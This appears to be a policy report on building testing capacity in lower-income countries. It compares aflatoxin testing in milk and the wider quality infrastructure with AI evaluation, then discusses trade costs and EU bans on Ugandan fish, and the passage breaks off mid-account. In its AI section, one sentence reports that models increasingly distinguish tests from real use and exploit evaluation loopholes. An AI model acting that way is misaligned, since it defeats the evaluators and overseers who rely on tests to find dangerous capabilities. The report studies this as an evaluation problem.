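# AI testing capacity in lower-income countries

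## What do metrology, conformity assessment and AI evaluation consist of?

Quality infrastructure is the network of public and private bodies that set standards, make measurements, test and certify products, accredit testers and certifiers, and police the market. It lets a builder trust the strength of steel, or a parent the safety of milk, without repeating the test. AI evaluation, the empirical testing of an AI model or system for its capabilities, safety properties or risks, has a similar purpose but a much shorter history. Countries differ widely in how much of either they can do for themselves. A government may lack laboratories and trained staff, or may only take part in tests that others design and run. There may also be no work for capable testers because nobody requires or pays for testing.

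Lower-income countries are those that the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income, based on national income per person. The term "Global South" has no fixed membership, so counts that rely on it can mislead. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists the ten members of that intergovernmental body. Kenya is the only lower-income member, but a count of "Global South" members could come to two by including Singapore, one of the world's richest economies, which helped lead the network's 2025 joint test of AI agents.

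### From a written limit to a withdrawn batch

In November 2026 Kosovo's food and veterinary agency ordered a batch of long-life milk off the market after a laboratory in Linz, Austria, found 0.065 micrograms of aflatoxin M1 per kilogram, above the permitted maximum of 0.050 (Morina, 2026, *AUV tërheq nga tregu një seri të qumështit VITA*). Cows excrete this toxin in their milk after eating mouldy feed. The decision relied on all five functions described in *Reaching the Full Potential of Standards with Quality Infrastructure*, a chapter of the World Bank's World Development Report 2025: standards, metrology, conformity assessment, accreditation and, for regulated goods, market surveillance.

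The first step is to choose a standard. The European Union allows 0.05 µg/kg of aflatoxin M1 in milk. *The certification of the mass fraction of aflatoxin M1* (Josephs, Koeber and colleagues, 2005) attributes that limit to a policy of keeping contamination as low as reasonably achievable, since scientists could identify no dose free of cancer risk. The Codex Alimentarius, the international food code, and the East African Community allow ten times as much, 0.5 µg/kg, according to *A Review of the Impact of Mycotoxins on Dairy Cattle Health*. *A Risk Assessment of Aflatoxin M1 Exposure* reports that 3% of milk samples in Nairobi exceeded 0.5 µg/kg and 56% exceeded 0.05 µg/kg, so more than half met the higher limit but not the lower one. According to the same paper, it was unclear which limit Kenya officially followed.

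A separate standard specifies the test method, and iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 14501:2021* lists its third edition. The analyst passes the milk through a column of antibodies that hold the toxin while the rest washes away. Liquid chromatography then separates the toxin from anything left. The toxin glows under ultraviolet light, and a brighter glow means there is more of it.

The laboratory uses metrology, the science of measurement, to convert brightness into micrograms. It runs solutions of known strength through its instrument and draws a calibration curve. HPC Standards' *Certificate of Analysis* for one such solution shows that the supplier established its strength by weighing toxin of 99.69% purity on balances calibrated with weights that trace back to national standards, and through them to the International System of Units. Metrologists call such an unbroken chain of comparisons traceability.

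Laboratories use a reference material, a sample whose content is already known, because a pure solution cannot show how much toxin the method loses in real milk. Josephs and colleagues made theirs by blending 65 grams of heavily contaminated milk powder into 45 kilograms of clean powder, then freeze-drying and bottling the mixture. Twelve experienced laboratories measured it. Each also added known amounts of toxin to clean powder to measure what share its method recovered, then corrected its results for the loss. The organisers rejected one laboratory's results because they varied too widely, and two more sets because nobody from those laboratories attended the evaluation meeting. Seven sets remained for the low-level powder, with a mean of 0.111 µg/kg.

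The certificate also carries an uncertainty, which combines several independent sources of error:

U = k × √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + u₄²)

Here u₁ is the uncertainty from the laboratories' measurements (2.2%), u₂ is the variation between bottles (0.9%), u₃ is possible change over six years of storage (7.4%), and u₄ is change in transport, which the team judged negligible. With the customary multiplier k = 2, U is about 16%, or 0.018 µg/kg, and most of it comes from storage.

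This kind of uncertainty matters in the Kosovo case. Josephs and colleagues cite a trial in which European laboratories used this type of method to measure the same milk, at concentrations around the EU limit, and their results had a relative standard deviation of 21 to 31%. At 0.065 µg/kg, that is 0.014 to 0.020 µg/kg, roughly the margin by which the batch failed. A good laboratory may do better today, but one result so close to the limit would have been weak grounds for a recall. The agency also had results from Kosovo's own laboratory, which had found excess toxin in three samples, and from laboratory tests in North Macedonia, which had found it in another product from the same dairy.

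Accreditation gives outsiders a reason to trust a laboratory's results. An accreditation body checks the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. Laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their results. EPTIS's *Aflatoxin M1 in milk* describes one such test, offered by South Africa's national metrology institute. Accreditation bodies also review one another, and on that basis countries can agree to accept each other's test results, which is called mutual recognition.

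Market surveillance is the part with legal force. Kosovo's agency told the dairy to stop selling the batch, retrieve it from shops and document the quantities, and it announced wider checks on raw milk and animal feed. Agencies can do this only where their inspectors reach. About 80% of Kenya's milk passes through informal markets, according to *Kenya's informal milk markets and the regulation–reality gap* (Blackmore, Guarin and colleagues, 2022), and the Nairobi researchers found no monitoring systems there. Blackmore and colleagues say that trust between traders and customers keeps some check on quality, but a better laboratory in Nairobi would make little difference to milk that nobody sends to it.

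Conformity assessment consists of testing, inspection and certification. In first-party assessment, the producer checks its own goods, as when a dairy runs an in-house laboratory. In second-party assessment, the buyer checks them, as when a supermarket chain tests a supplier's milk. In third-party assessment, a body independent of both does so. The World Bank notes that private firms do most of this work worldwide.

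### How people test AI

AI evaluation can be divided in the same way. Developers test their own models, companies test models before buying them, and outside evaluators, including government AI safety institutes, test models they neither made nor plan to use.

The most standardised tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks are multiple choice, while others require open-ended answers, which a person or, often, another language model marks against a rubric. In red-teaming, testers look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. In agent tests, they give a model tools and a long task, such as finding and fixing a software fault, and the result depends partly on the software they build around the model. Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with AI than with, for example, an ordinary internet search. An AI audit is a structured,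 documented assessment of a particular system in use or close to use, made by someone other than its developer.

The guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued in July 2026 covers only automated benchmarks, not red-teaming, agents, uplift studies or the interpretation of results. It recommends that evaluators first define what they want to measure (the construct) and then show that the test measures it. It also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A badly phrased prompt can make a capable model look weak, so evaluators may revise their prompts over several rounds. Two competent teams can therefore reach different scores for the same model. Milk analysts have a similar problem when their method fails to recover all of a toxin, but they can measure the loss by adding a known amount of the toxin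 to clean milk. AI evaluators have no agreed way to do the same by adding a known amount of capability to a model.

### Access to the model, and the setting around it

An inspector who buys a carton of milk has everything needed to test it, but an AI evaluator often lacks the access a test requires. Query-only access lets a tester send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer would. Access to internals adds the model's parameters and the intermediate calculations behind each answer. A tester with this access can, for example, retrain the model slightly to find out whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use.

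*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) draws on earlier research which found that being able only to query a model is insufficient for many rigorous audits. It adopts a standard for outside evaluators in which open-ended querying is the minimum and access to the model's internals is the ideal. Developers also set the terms of query access, and may restrict who is eligible, for how long, and what they may publish. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, remove that dependence, but the tester then needs hardware powerful enough to run them.

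Even full access to a model is not enough to judge how well it will work in practice, because people seldom use a model on its own. They use a system that combines the model with the developer's instructions, documents it can search, filters on its inputs and outputs, and an interface for a particular set of users. Those users' needs also differ. One employer using software to sort job applications may want to miss no strong candidate, while another mainly wants to screen out the unqualified. The same model, with the same benchmark score, could serve one of them well and the other badly. Adan and colleagues distinguish technical adequacy, meaning a test's rigour and scale, from contextual validity, meaning its fit to the place where people will use the system. A large and careful benchmark can still be a poor guide to how a chatbot will perform in a district clinic.

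### Milk and models compared

| Part of the system | Aflatoxin in milk | AI evaluation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Micrograms per kilogram | Score on a particular set of tasks |
| Test method | International standard, third edition | Voluntary guidance, mainly for benchmarks |
| Reference material | Milk powder with a certified value and uncertainty | Test sets, some of which models may have met in training |
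| Traceability | Unbroken chain to the International System of Units | No equivalent chain |
| Testers' competence | ISO/IEC 17025 and proficiency tests | No settled criteria for those who test models |
| Enforcement | Withdrawal from sale | Mostly voluntary commitments, with legal duties in a few jurisdictions |

AI evaluation has no common unit of measurement, which causes many of its other difficulties. A microgram is the same in Linz and Nairobi, but a score of 70% on one benchmark has no fixed relation to 70% on another, and evaluators have no common quantity to which they could trace both. They can compare models on a single benchmark if they hold the scoring constant, but once the leading models all score near the top, the benchmark no longer separates them.

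Publishing a benchmark can make it less reliable, because a model trained on the questions or their format may score higher than it would on unseen ones. Physical reference materials don't have this problem, since publishing the certified value of a milk powder doesn't change the milk on sale. Keeping benchmark questions secret reduces the risk but makes it harder for outsiders to check what the test contains.

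An AI model is also less stable under testing than milk, which contains the same toxin whether or not anyone is testing it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, found it increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. This problem may be harder to fix than the lack of a unit of measurement.

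### What measurement and standards bodies had built by late 2026

Britain's metrology institute, the National Physical Laboratory, now has a programme dedicated to AI measurement. Its *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* gives 10 November 2026 as the date of the opening event. The centre aims to develop ways to define what a test measures, quantify its uncertainty and make results repeatable and comparable. The contract notice, Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), values the contract at £10.5 million before tax, over four years from April 2026. The programme is only starting, and such work can be slow. European officials commissioned the first reference powders for aflatoxin M1 in 1985, and twenty years later laboratories were still struggling to measure the toxin accurately at very low levels.

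In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is responsible for this work. Early in 2026 it published draft practices for benchmark testing, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The international network based its July guidance partly on that draft. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported that NIST has also launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. This addresses the problem of leaked questions, at least for the tests NIST runs itself.

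Progress on uncertainty has been more concrete. A model that answers 140 of 200 questions correctly scores 70%, with a standard error of about three percentage points if the questions are a random sample of those someone might have asked. Many small differences between models are no bigger than that. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report, recommend explicit statistical models of the answers. In the simplest version of this approach, the chance p of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

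log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Fitting such an equation to many answers lets an evaluator estimate how hard each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from the choice of questions. These estimates are similar to the uncertainty statement on a reference powder, but they don't show whether the questions were the right ones to ask.

Rules for the testers are further behind. Adan and colleagues cite surveys which found that AI auditors lack shared standards, tools and legal protections. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but it does not specify who is competent to run them. In January 2026 BMTA, a British association for measurement and testing, reported that the United Kingdom's accreditation body had granted the standards organisation BSI the world's first accreditation for certifying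 AI. The accreditation body had been developing a scheme for AI management systems, the procedures by which an organisation governs its AI work. A certificate of that kind can show that a company has a process for testing its models, but a regulator who wants to know how often a particular model fails still needs someone to measure it.

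## How unevenly is testing capacity spread in other sectors, and why does the gap last?

Richer countries generally have more testing capacity than poorer ones, though income does not explain everything. The broadest comparison is the Global Quality Infrastructure Index, which ranks 185 economies and is compiled by the consulting firm Mesopartner with funding from the German government. *Global Quality Infrastructure Index Report 2023* (Harmes-Liedtke, Muñoz and Waltos, 2024) shows that Germany, China, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan stayed at the top from 2020 to the 2023 edition. In the newest edition, presented in December 2025, Uzbekistan, a lower-middle-income country, ranked 52nd (UzDaily, *Uzbekistan Ranks 52nd in Global Quality Infrastructure Index GQII-2025*), the place Viet Nam had held two years earlier.

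The World Bank plotted the 2023 scores against national income per person and found that richer countries tend to score higher. Harmes-Liedtke, Ramkissoon and colleagues, in *The Evolution of Quality Infrastructure*, give the 2023 ranks of seven countries:

| Country | Income group in 2023 | Overall | Metrology | Standards | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | High | 8 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
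| Brazil | Upper-middle | 17 | 10 | 18 | 24 |
| Malaysia | Upper-middle | 33 | 40 | 27 | 29 |
| Colombia | Upper-middle | 39 | 41 | 44 | 31 |
| Viet Nam | Lower-middle | 52 | 66 | 62 | 37 |
| Kenya | Lower-middle | 56 | 51 | 64 | 64 |
| Ethiopia | Low | 83 | 95 | 83 | 79 |

The overall ranking follows income group exactly, but the other columns follow it less closely. Kenya ranks 15 places above Viet Nam in metrology but 27 places below it in accreditation.

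Counts of accredited bodies show how wide the gap can be. Brazil's national institute, INMETRO, accredits more than 3,400 laboratories, inspectors and certifiers. By contrast, *The Global Accreditation Experience Index* (Ramkissoon and Harmes-Liedtke, 2026) explains that the rules for international recognition provide for accreditation bodies with fewer than four clients, which may face an early re-examination. Its index combines the number of fields in which a country has recognised accreditation with the years it has held each recognition. Harmes-Liedtke (2025) found that high-income economies with large trade volumes lead on both. Georgia has gained broad coverage only recently, while Viet Nam has long experience in fewer fields.

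Africa has its own quality infrastructure index, which sorts the African Union's 55 members into five levels. In 2023 the top level held six countries: Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, South Africa, Tanzania and Tunisia. The next three levels held 13 each, and the remaining ten countries had very limited quality infrastructure or none. All of the top six except South Africa were lower-income countries, while the richer oil exporters Gabon, Libya and Equatorial Guinea were in the bottom two levels. The top three levels grew from 25 countries in 2014 to 32 in 2023. Six countries went backwards, including Cameroon, where Harmes-Liedtke and colleagues blame inefficient institutions and chronic underfunding, particularly of metrology.

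African institutions assess themselves for this index. *Quality Infrastructure Maturity and Trajectories* (Harmes-Liedtke, Ramkissoon and Schoen, 2025) notes that this makes the index less objective and that top marks can hide a need for further work. Kenya shared first place in Africa in 2023 but ranked 56th in the world.

The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) publishes a third index, which relates quality infrastructure to the UN's development goals. Its scores correlate closely with Mesopartner's, but the two indexes share some data, so the agreement is weak confirmation. Important parts of UNIDO's index rely on surveys. Its 2022 and 2024 rankings are not comparable, so they cannot be used to tell whether the gap is narrowing. UNIDO, Mesopartner and Germany's metrology institute planned to publish a joint index in 2026.

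### What goes into a rank

Mesopartner gives equal weight to metrology, standardisation and accreditation, and builds each component from several indicators. For each indicator it ranks the countries and converts the rank to a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 × (1 − (rank − 1) / (n − 1))

Here n is the number of countries with data. If all 185 have data, the first country scores 100, the 56th scores 70 and the last scores 0. Ranking puts memberships and laboratory counts on one scale, but it discards how large the gaps between countries are. The leading country could have ten times as many laboratories as the second and still score only about half a point more. The index is therefore a poor measure of how concentrated the world's laboratories are.

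*Deconstructing Quality Infrastructure* (Harmes-Liedtke, Pietrobelli and colleagues, 2026) lists all 16 indicators and how Mesopartner combines them, so readers can work out how much each one contributes. Membership of international bodies and seats on their committees make up about 58% of the total. Some of these memberships, such as those that depend on peer review, are hard to earn. The main indicator of measurement capability is the number of technical fields, out of nine, in which a country has internationally recognised capabilities, and it contributes about 7%. The number of accredited testing laboratories contributes only about 2%, while the number of management-system certificates held by companies contributes about 8%.

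The main weakness is the use of certificates as an indicator. The World Bank objects that they are an outcome of quality infrastructure, not a measure of capability, because their number also depends on how many firms want them. A country will score badly if few firms want certificates, even if its auditors are competent, or if it has no auditors to meet demand. The score therefore doesn't show whether the country needs more customers or more training and equipment.

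Two other features count against poorer countries in particular. Unaccredited laboratories do not appear in the data, however good their work. Mesopartner enters a zero where a country has no data, which makes poor record-keeping look like a lack of capacity.

In their 2026 paper, Harmes-Liedtke and colleagues recalculated the 2023 ranking to see how much it depended on the method. Treating missing data differently moved countries by an average of three places. Dividing some of the counts by population moved them by an average of nearly five, but India moved 26 places, Brazil 21 and Indonesia 19, because a populous country can have many laboratories in total but few per million people.

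Rankings shifted most when the researchers weighted the three components by their statistical association with GDP, which gave standardisation 72% of the total weight. Haiti rose from 174th to 142nd and Uganda from 121st to 99th, while Eswatini fell from 110th to 143rd. The leading countries stayed near the top throughout.

These GDP-based weights are hard to defend. Rich countries can afford more quality infrastructure, so the association with GDP does not show which component helps an economy most, as the paper acknowledges. Metrology received 9% of the weight even though its estimated association with GDP was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test was also not independent, because its four authors include the index's founder and the head of its data analysis. Their advice to place lower-ranking countries in broad groups is still sensible, because Viet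 Nam and Kenya are four places apart and the average country moved further than that when the researchers adjusted for population.

### High fixed costs and few customers

An accreditation body needs trained assessors, offices and regular international reviews however many clients it has. The World Bank cites an estimate that such a body needs revenue from 200 to 250 accreditations to break even. Each accreditation typically lasts four or five years, so a body of that size would handle roughly 40 to 60 renewals a year.

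Suppose that the break-even point is 225 and a country has only 60 laboratories and certifiers to accredit. If the body's costs are fixed and it charges the usual fees, its income covers

60 / 225 = 27%

of its budget, and the government has to find the other 73%. To manage without a subsidy, the body would have to charge 225 / 60 = 3.75 times as much. Some clients would then drop out, leaving fewer to share the same costs, and fees would have to rise again. Brazil, with more than 3,400 accredited bodies, is about 15 times over the threshold.

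Kenya has a larger economy than most lower-income countries, yet until recently its government covered 80% of its accreditation body's budget. If the other 20% all came from fees, that income equaled the fees from about 40 to 50 accreditations under the World Bank's estimate. The number of clients could be higher if Kenya charges them less.

Some countries share an accreditation body to avoid this problem. The 2023 index included 31 economies covered by such bodies. One in southern Africa serves 14 countries and has 21 full-time staff and nearly 100 outside experts.

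Governments almost everywhere pay for national measurement standards, because these are extremely expensive and have only a few specialised users. Routine chemical and electrical tests cost less and have many buyers, so they attract private firms once there is enough industry. Across 32 countries the World Bank examined, the private share of accredited testing and calibration laboratories tends to rise with income.

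Testing may also cost more in poorer countries. Staff are cheaper there, but laboratories have to import equipment and supplies, and they pay more for capital. Certifiers often fly in auditors from abroad and sometimes hire interpreters. Where no suitable laboratory exists, firms have to ship their samples to another country. The World Bank considers the higher cost likely but not established, because the data for a systematic comparison with rich countries do not exist.

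Small firms find these costs hardest to bear. Makers of surgical instruments in Pakistan told World Bank staff that meeting the EU's medical device rules could cost up to €200,000 in the first year and €30,000 a year after that. The smaller manufacturers have annual sales of between €20,000 and €300,000. These figures come from interviews with the industry's association, which has an interest in stressing the burden, but many of its members could not afford even half as much. In East Africa, small coffee, cocoa and horticulture businesses may pay $2,000 to $15,000 for an audit against one private farming standard, and then spend more than $12,000 on average changing their production methods.

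### The low-demand trap

High costs would matter less if there were already demand for testing. The World Bank describes a trap in which firms don't ask for testing because nobody offers it locally, and laboratories don't open because nobody asks for it. Both are responding sensibly to each other, so the trap can last indefinitely.

Suppose, for example, that a milk-testing laboratory needs 50 regular clients to survive. Ten dairies already send samples abroad, and another 70 would buy tests if they could get results nearby within a day. An investor who counts only existing customers finds ten and stays away, although a laboratory would attract 80 and make a profit. A temporary government subsidy could get it started.

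If only 20 more dairies were interested, the laboratory would have 30 clients and would lose money for as long as it stayed open. Before anyone builds a laboratory, the two countries look the same from the outside, with little testing and little demand for it. But only the first is in a trap, since the second's market is too small to support a laboratory even after one is built.

Governments that mistake one for the other end up with what the World Bank calls "white elephant" laboratories, which often fall into disuse when there is no money for spare parts and chemicals. But if governments wait for demand, exporters who need certificates go to foreign laboratories, and a local one that opens later may struggle to win them back.

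Development agencies have tended to work on the supply side. According to a 2020 World Bank survey cited by Harmes-Liedtke and colleagues, 14 of them had committed $255 million to quality infrastructure. The researchers say such aid often expands services without enough thought about who will use them. In many countries, testing and standards bodies must hand their fees to the national treasury, so even a laboratory that attracts customers may have nothing to reinvest.

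Cheap tests can encourage demand but also keep competitors out. An aflatoxin test in Ethiopia costs less than 5% of the price in Kenya because the government subsidises the state-owned company that provides it. This helps dairies and grain traders that could not otherwise afford a test, but a private laboratory would find it almost impossible to match the price, and the state has to keep paying. The World Bank's rule of thumb is to help firms pay for private testing, for example with vouchers, instead of running government laboratories. This makes sense where private laboratories exist or would open quickly, which is much less likely in the poorest countries.

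Regulation can create demand more directly, since a producer who has to show a test result before selling will look for a laboratory. This works only if inspectors enforce the rule. Where they don't, honest producers pay for tests that their competitors skip. But stricter enforcement can push small firms out of the formal economy, which would leave the laboratory with fewer customers.

The trap is a plausible explanation for why so little changes, but researchers have not measured how common it is. A review that the World Bank cites found only 132 articles on quality infrastructure as a whole published between 1998 and 2023, and few used robust statistical methods. Mesopartner's rankings go back only to 2020, so they cover too short a period to show a country entering or leaving such a trap.

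### When one body does several jobs

Countries with few trained staff often give one organisation several tasks. The World Bank and the International Organization for Standardization surveyed 116 national standards bodies and reported that 95% of those in low-income countries also assess conformity, compared with 80% in lower-middle-income countries. The 95% figure is rough because only 13 of the bodies were in low-income countries. No whole number out of 13 comes to 95%, so the figure may be an average across several services. It is clearer that standards bodies in richer countries tend to offer fewer services.

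Combining these jobs saves money but creates a conflict of interest. A body that writes standards and sells certificates may write requirements that suit its own services. Customers may also assume that its certificates are more reliable than a competitor's because it wrote the standard. The temptation to favour its own services is greater when the body needs the income. On average, standards bodies earn 19% of their revenue from conformity assessment, but the share is nearly 40% in lower-middle-income countries.

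Accreditation makes the conflict worse, because an organisation that certifies products and also accredits certifiers is judging its competitors and, in effect, itself. In the survey, 22 of the 116 bodies set standards, assessed conformity and carried out accreditation, and most of them were in low- and middle-income countries. Foreign buyers have good reason to discount results from such a system, which makes local testing less valuable and further weakens demand for it.

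Separate accounts and staff can reduce the risk, although that is difficult when both sides need the same few experts. Even then, someone has to pay the independent tester. The World Bank cites a field experiment in India by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in which outside auditors consistently under-reported industrial pollution when the factories paid them directly. When the money came from a central fund and inspectors checked some of the audits at random, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less.

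### A path in three phases

The World Bank recommends building quality infrastructure in three phases, called basics, broaden and balance. In the first, the government concentrates on a few dangerous or economically important products and does much of the testing itself, because private laboratories do not yet have a market. India took this approach in the 1980s, when it required certification for goods such as cement and compressed-gas cylinders. In this phase, the government also invests in metrology and standards, but it can rely on foreign accreditation because there are few laboratories to accredit.

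In the second phase, regulation covers more products and private testers enter the market. The government does less testing and puts more effort into ensuring that private testers are competent. The Kyrgyz Republic made this change in the early 2000s. Its standards body had been certifying products against more than 23,000 mandatory standards, and the government opened that work to competition and introduced accreditation.

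By the third phase, private firms do most of the testing, and the government checks goods on the market and penalises violations. Türkiye moved towards this model as it aligned its rules with the EU's. Before that, it relied on 1,500 mandatory standards, many of which required state checks before sale.

The order matters because a laboratory cannot produce reliable results with uncalibrated instruments, but it can operate for years with foreign accreditation. Building these institutions also takes a long time, even with strong state backing and large exporters who need the services. South Korea had both, and it joined the international treaty on measurement in 1959, set up its metrology institute in 1975 and started its laboratory accreditation scheme in 1992.

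The World Bank says there is no blueprint, and Harmes-Liedtke and colleagues conclude from seven country cases that progress does not rise steadily with income. Their rankings only partly support this, because the overall order matches the countries' income groups. They also chose only countries that had made significant efforts with foreign support, which leaves out places where such efforts never began. The evidence that progress can diverge from income is stronger for individual institutions. Brazil was among the first signatories of the measurement treaty in 1875, but the council in charge of its national quality policy did not meet between 2017 and April 2023. Ethiopia split its single quality authority into four specialised bodies in 2010, a reform that usually comes later, although a state-owned company still dominates testing there. Kenya is richer and has many private laboratories,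 but one bureau still sets standards, assesses conformity and regulates.

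## What has weak testing capacity cost in trade?

An exporter in a country without recognised testers can still sell abroad, but it has to buy proof of compliance elsewhere, which takes money and time. It is harder to establish how much this reduces a country's total exports. The best-known estimate looks much weaker after a second study, and most of the research measures how strict a foreign rule is, not whether exporters could show they met it.

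### How a test result crosses a border

If a laboratory in Nairobi tests a shipment of peanuts for a buyer in Hamburg, mutual recognition lets the buyer rely on the result without investigating the laboratory. The accreditation body that approved the laboratory must first pass a review by its foreign counterparts under ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. It then signs a recognition arrangement, and the other signatories agree to accept results from the laboratories it has accredited.

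Harmes-Liedtke and colleagues describe two recognition arrangements, one for testing and inspection and one for certification. The organisations behind them planned to merge in January 2026. Recognition covers particular fields, so a body's food-safety certifiers may be recognised abroad while its other certifiers are not.

National measurement institutes have a separate arrangement under the International Committee for Weights and Measures. Each institute declares what it can measure, over what range and with what uncertainty. It supports these claims by measuring the same objects as other institutes and comparing the results, and foreign experts review the claims. The approved capabilities go into a public database. If the Nairobi laboratory calibrates its balance through an institute with a suitable entry, a buyer in Hamburg has good reason to think that a gram measured in Nairobi matches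 a gram measured in Germany.

Accreditation does not guarantee acceptance everywhere, despite the accreditation bodies' slogan, "Accredited once, accepted everywhere". The World Bank points out that accreditation shows a laboratory is competent but does not authorise it to test for a regulator. National law can require further approval, and in regulated sectors it often overrides the accreditation bodies' arrangement.

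Joining takes money, staff time and repeated peer assessments, on top of the cost of running an accreditation body that may have too few clients to support itself. Southern Africa has a shared body because only two of the 16 members of the Southern African Development Community had their own when the community's trade agreements took effect. A country without its own body is not cut off from world trade, because its laboratories can use foreign accreditation, though they may pay more for their assessments.

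### What a firm pays when its country is outside

If foreign buyers don't accept local certificates, a firm may have to pay for the same test twice, once for its own regulator and once for the customer's. Sending samples abroad often makes commercial sense, and firms in rich countries do it too. But it works badly for perishable goods and for bulk commodities sold at short notice, because the cargo may spoil or lose its buyer before the result arrives.

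For one of the Pakistani surgical instrument makers described earlier, with annual sales of €100,000, the total cost of complying with EU rules could be as much as two years' sales at the start and 30% of sales in each later year. For a maker with annual sales of €20,000, the bottom of the range, the recurring cost alone would be one and a half times sales.

Better testing in Pakistan would remove only part of this cost. The World Bank separates the cost of meeting a standard, including consultants, training and new equipment, from the cost of demonstrating compliance, including audits, tests and the delays they cause, but it does not divide the Pakistani figures this way. Its figures for small East African farm businesses give a rough idea of the proportions. The audit accounts for 14% to 56% of the combined cost of changing production and being audited. A local auditor would save the travel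 costs and perhaps an interpreter's fee, but would still charge for the audit.

A local laboratory may also lack legal standing. EU law can require an assessment by a body that the authorities have specifically authorised, so a Pakistani laboratory could have internationally recognised accreditation and still be unable to issue the certificate an exporter needs.

### The aflatoxin dispute

A border inspector may turn food away because the importing country's limit is unusually strict, because the food would fail even a lenient limit, or because the exporter has no acceptable proof that it passes. A better laboratory would directly solve only the last problem, although it could help a producer find contamination earlier. The most famous study of food standards and African trade was about the first problem, strict limits.

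In *A race to the top?*, Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh (2001) estimated how new EU limits on aflatoxins would affect African exports of cereals, nuts and dried fruit. Using data on 15 European and nine African countries from 1989 to 1998, they concluded that the limits would cut these exports by 64%, or $670 million, compared with their level under international standards. The limits would prevent about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year, or roughly one death every two years in the EU at the time.

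In a May 2001 speech quoted by APSnet, Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, used the estimate to say that the regulation "costs Africa $750 million each year". But the EU did not adopt its unified limits until 2002, so he was presenting a forecast as a loss that had already happened.

Economists usually study such questions with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of the market, the exporter's supply and the costs of trading. A simplified version for aflatoxin is:

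ln(trade) = a + b × ln(limit) + c × ln(importer's GDP) + d × ln(exporter's supply) + e × ln(distance)

The important number is b, which measures how strongly imports respond to the permitted level of aflatoxin. If b equals 1, a country that halves that level will import half as much. *What price precaution?* (Otsuki and Wilson, 2001), a companion study of groundnuts (peanuts), found that a 10% tighter limit would reduce European imports of edible groundnuts by 11%, which puts b slightly above 1.

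Xiong and Beghin (2010), in *Aflatoxin Redux*, returned to the question once the EU rule had been in force for several years. They extended the original data to 2006 and studied groundnuts only, with 14 European importers and the same number of African exporters as before. Their estimates of b depended heavily on whether the model also included a separate constant for each importing country:

| Product | b without importer constants | b with importer constants |
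|---|---|---|
| Edible groundnuts | 0.98 | −0.59, not significant |
| Groundnut oil | 0.90 | 1.34, not significant |
| Groundnuts for processing | 0.28, not significant | 0.14, not significant |

They came close to the earlier result for edible groundnuts when they left out the constants, but found no significant effect for any of the three products when they included the constants.

The constants matter because countries with strict limits may differ from others in ways that also affect trade. Perhaps their consumers eat fewer peanuts, or their importers have long-standing suppliers in other parts of the world. Without constants, a model's estimate of the aflatoxin limit's effect can include the effects of such differences. Otsuki and his co-authors could not easily have included constants, because they had each country's limit from a single survey and had to assume that it stayed the same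 throughout. The constants would have absorbed the effect of the limit as well. Xiong and Beghin had limits that changed over time because of the 2002 reform. Before it, national limits for the most toxic form of aflatoxin ranged from 1 to 25 parts per billion, and afterwards all were 2, which for a few countries was looser than their old limit.

The original study also left out pairs of countries that did not trade, so it could not show whether strict limits prevented trade from starting. This is a serious omission because 88% of the possible flows of edible groundnuts were zero. But when Xiong and Beghin modelled the decision to trade separately, the limit had little effect on that decision either, and their other results barely changed. The disagreement therefore comes mainly from the importer constants.

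I would not read the later study as proof that strict limits are harmless.

The study's estimate for groundnut oil is larger than before but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Of 36 estimates using different methods and measures of supply, four showed a significant reduction in trade, all for groundnut oil, and two showed a significant increase, both for edible groundnuts. The study does not cover cereals or dried fruit, which were part of the $670 million.

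Xiong and Beghin think African supply was the real constraint. They measured supply mainly by each country's total exports, which tend to rise and fall with its exports to Europe. When they used food supply data from another source, the relationship was weaker. They also cite work by Diaz Rios, Jaffee and Henson reporting that inspectors in several cases found African shipments far above even the more lenient international limits. Those shipments would have failed whatever the EU had decided in 2002.

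Stricter standards might also raise demand by reassuring consumers, which could cancel out the extra cost. Xiong and Beghin consider an exact balance far-fetched, but there is some evidence that standards raise demand. *Trade Costs and Demand-Enhancing Effects of Agrifood Standards* (2021) reports that standards raised the price of agricultural exports from sub-Saharan Africa to rich countries and increased the volume traded. The benefit goes mainly to exporters who can comply.

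None of this research isolates the cost of weak testing. Xiong and Beghin's model has no measure of laboratories or accreditation, and it includes a separate constant for each African country. If a country's laboratories were poor throughout the period, that constant would absorb the effect.

### Fish from Lake Victoria

The EU's restrictions on Ugandan fish come closer to showing what happens when a country can't prove that its food is safe. Between 1997 and 2000 the EU imposed several bans, after findings of salmonella, an outbreak of cholera and reports that fishermen were using poison. Before the 1999 ban, chilled Nile perch had made up 70 to 75% of export volumes, and most of it went to Europe by air, according to Down To Earth.

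*Bans, Tests and Alchemy* (Ponte, 2005) studies how Uganda's fish industry responded to EU bans on its fish. A later version notes that the EU gave no scientific proof that the fish were unsafe, and justified the bans by the poor performance of Uganda's system of regulation and monitoring. An account published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, lists five EU inspection missions from March 1997 to November 2000, which dealt first with general hygiene and later with guarantees about pesticide residues. The EU also objected to the structure of the Ugandan authority responsible for fish safety.

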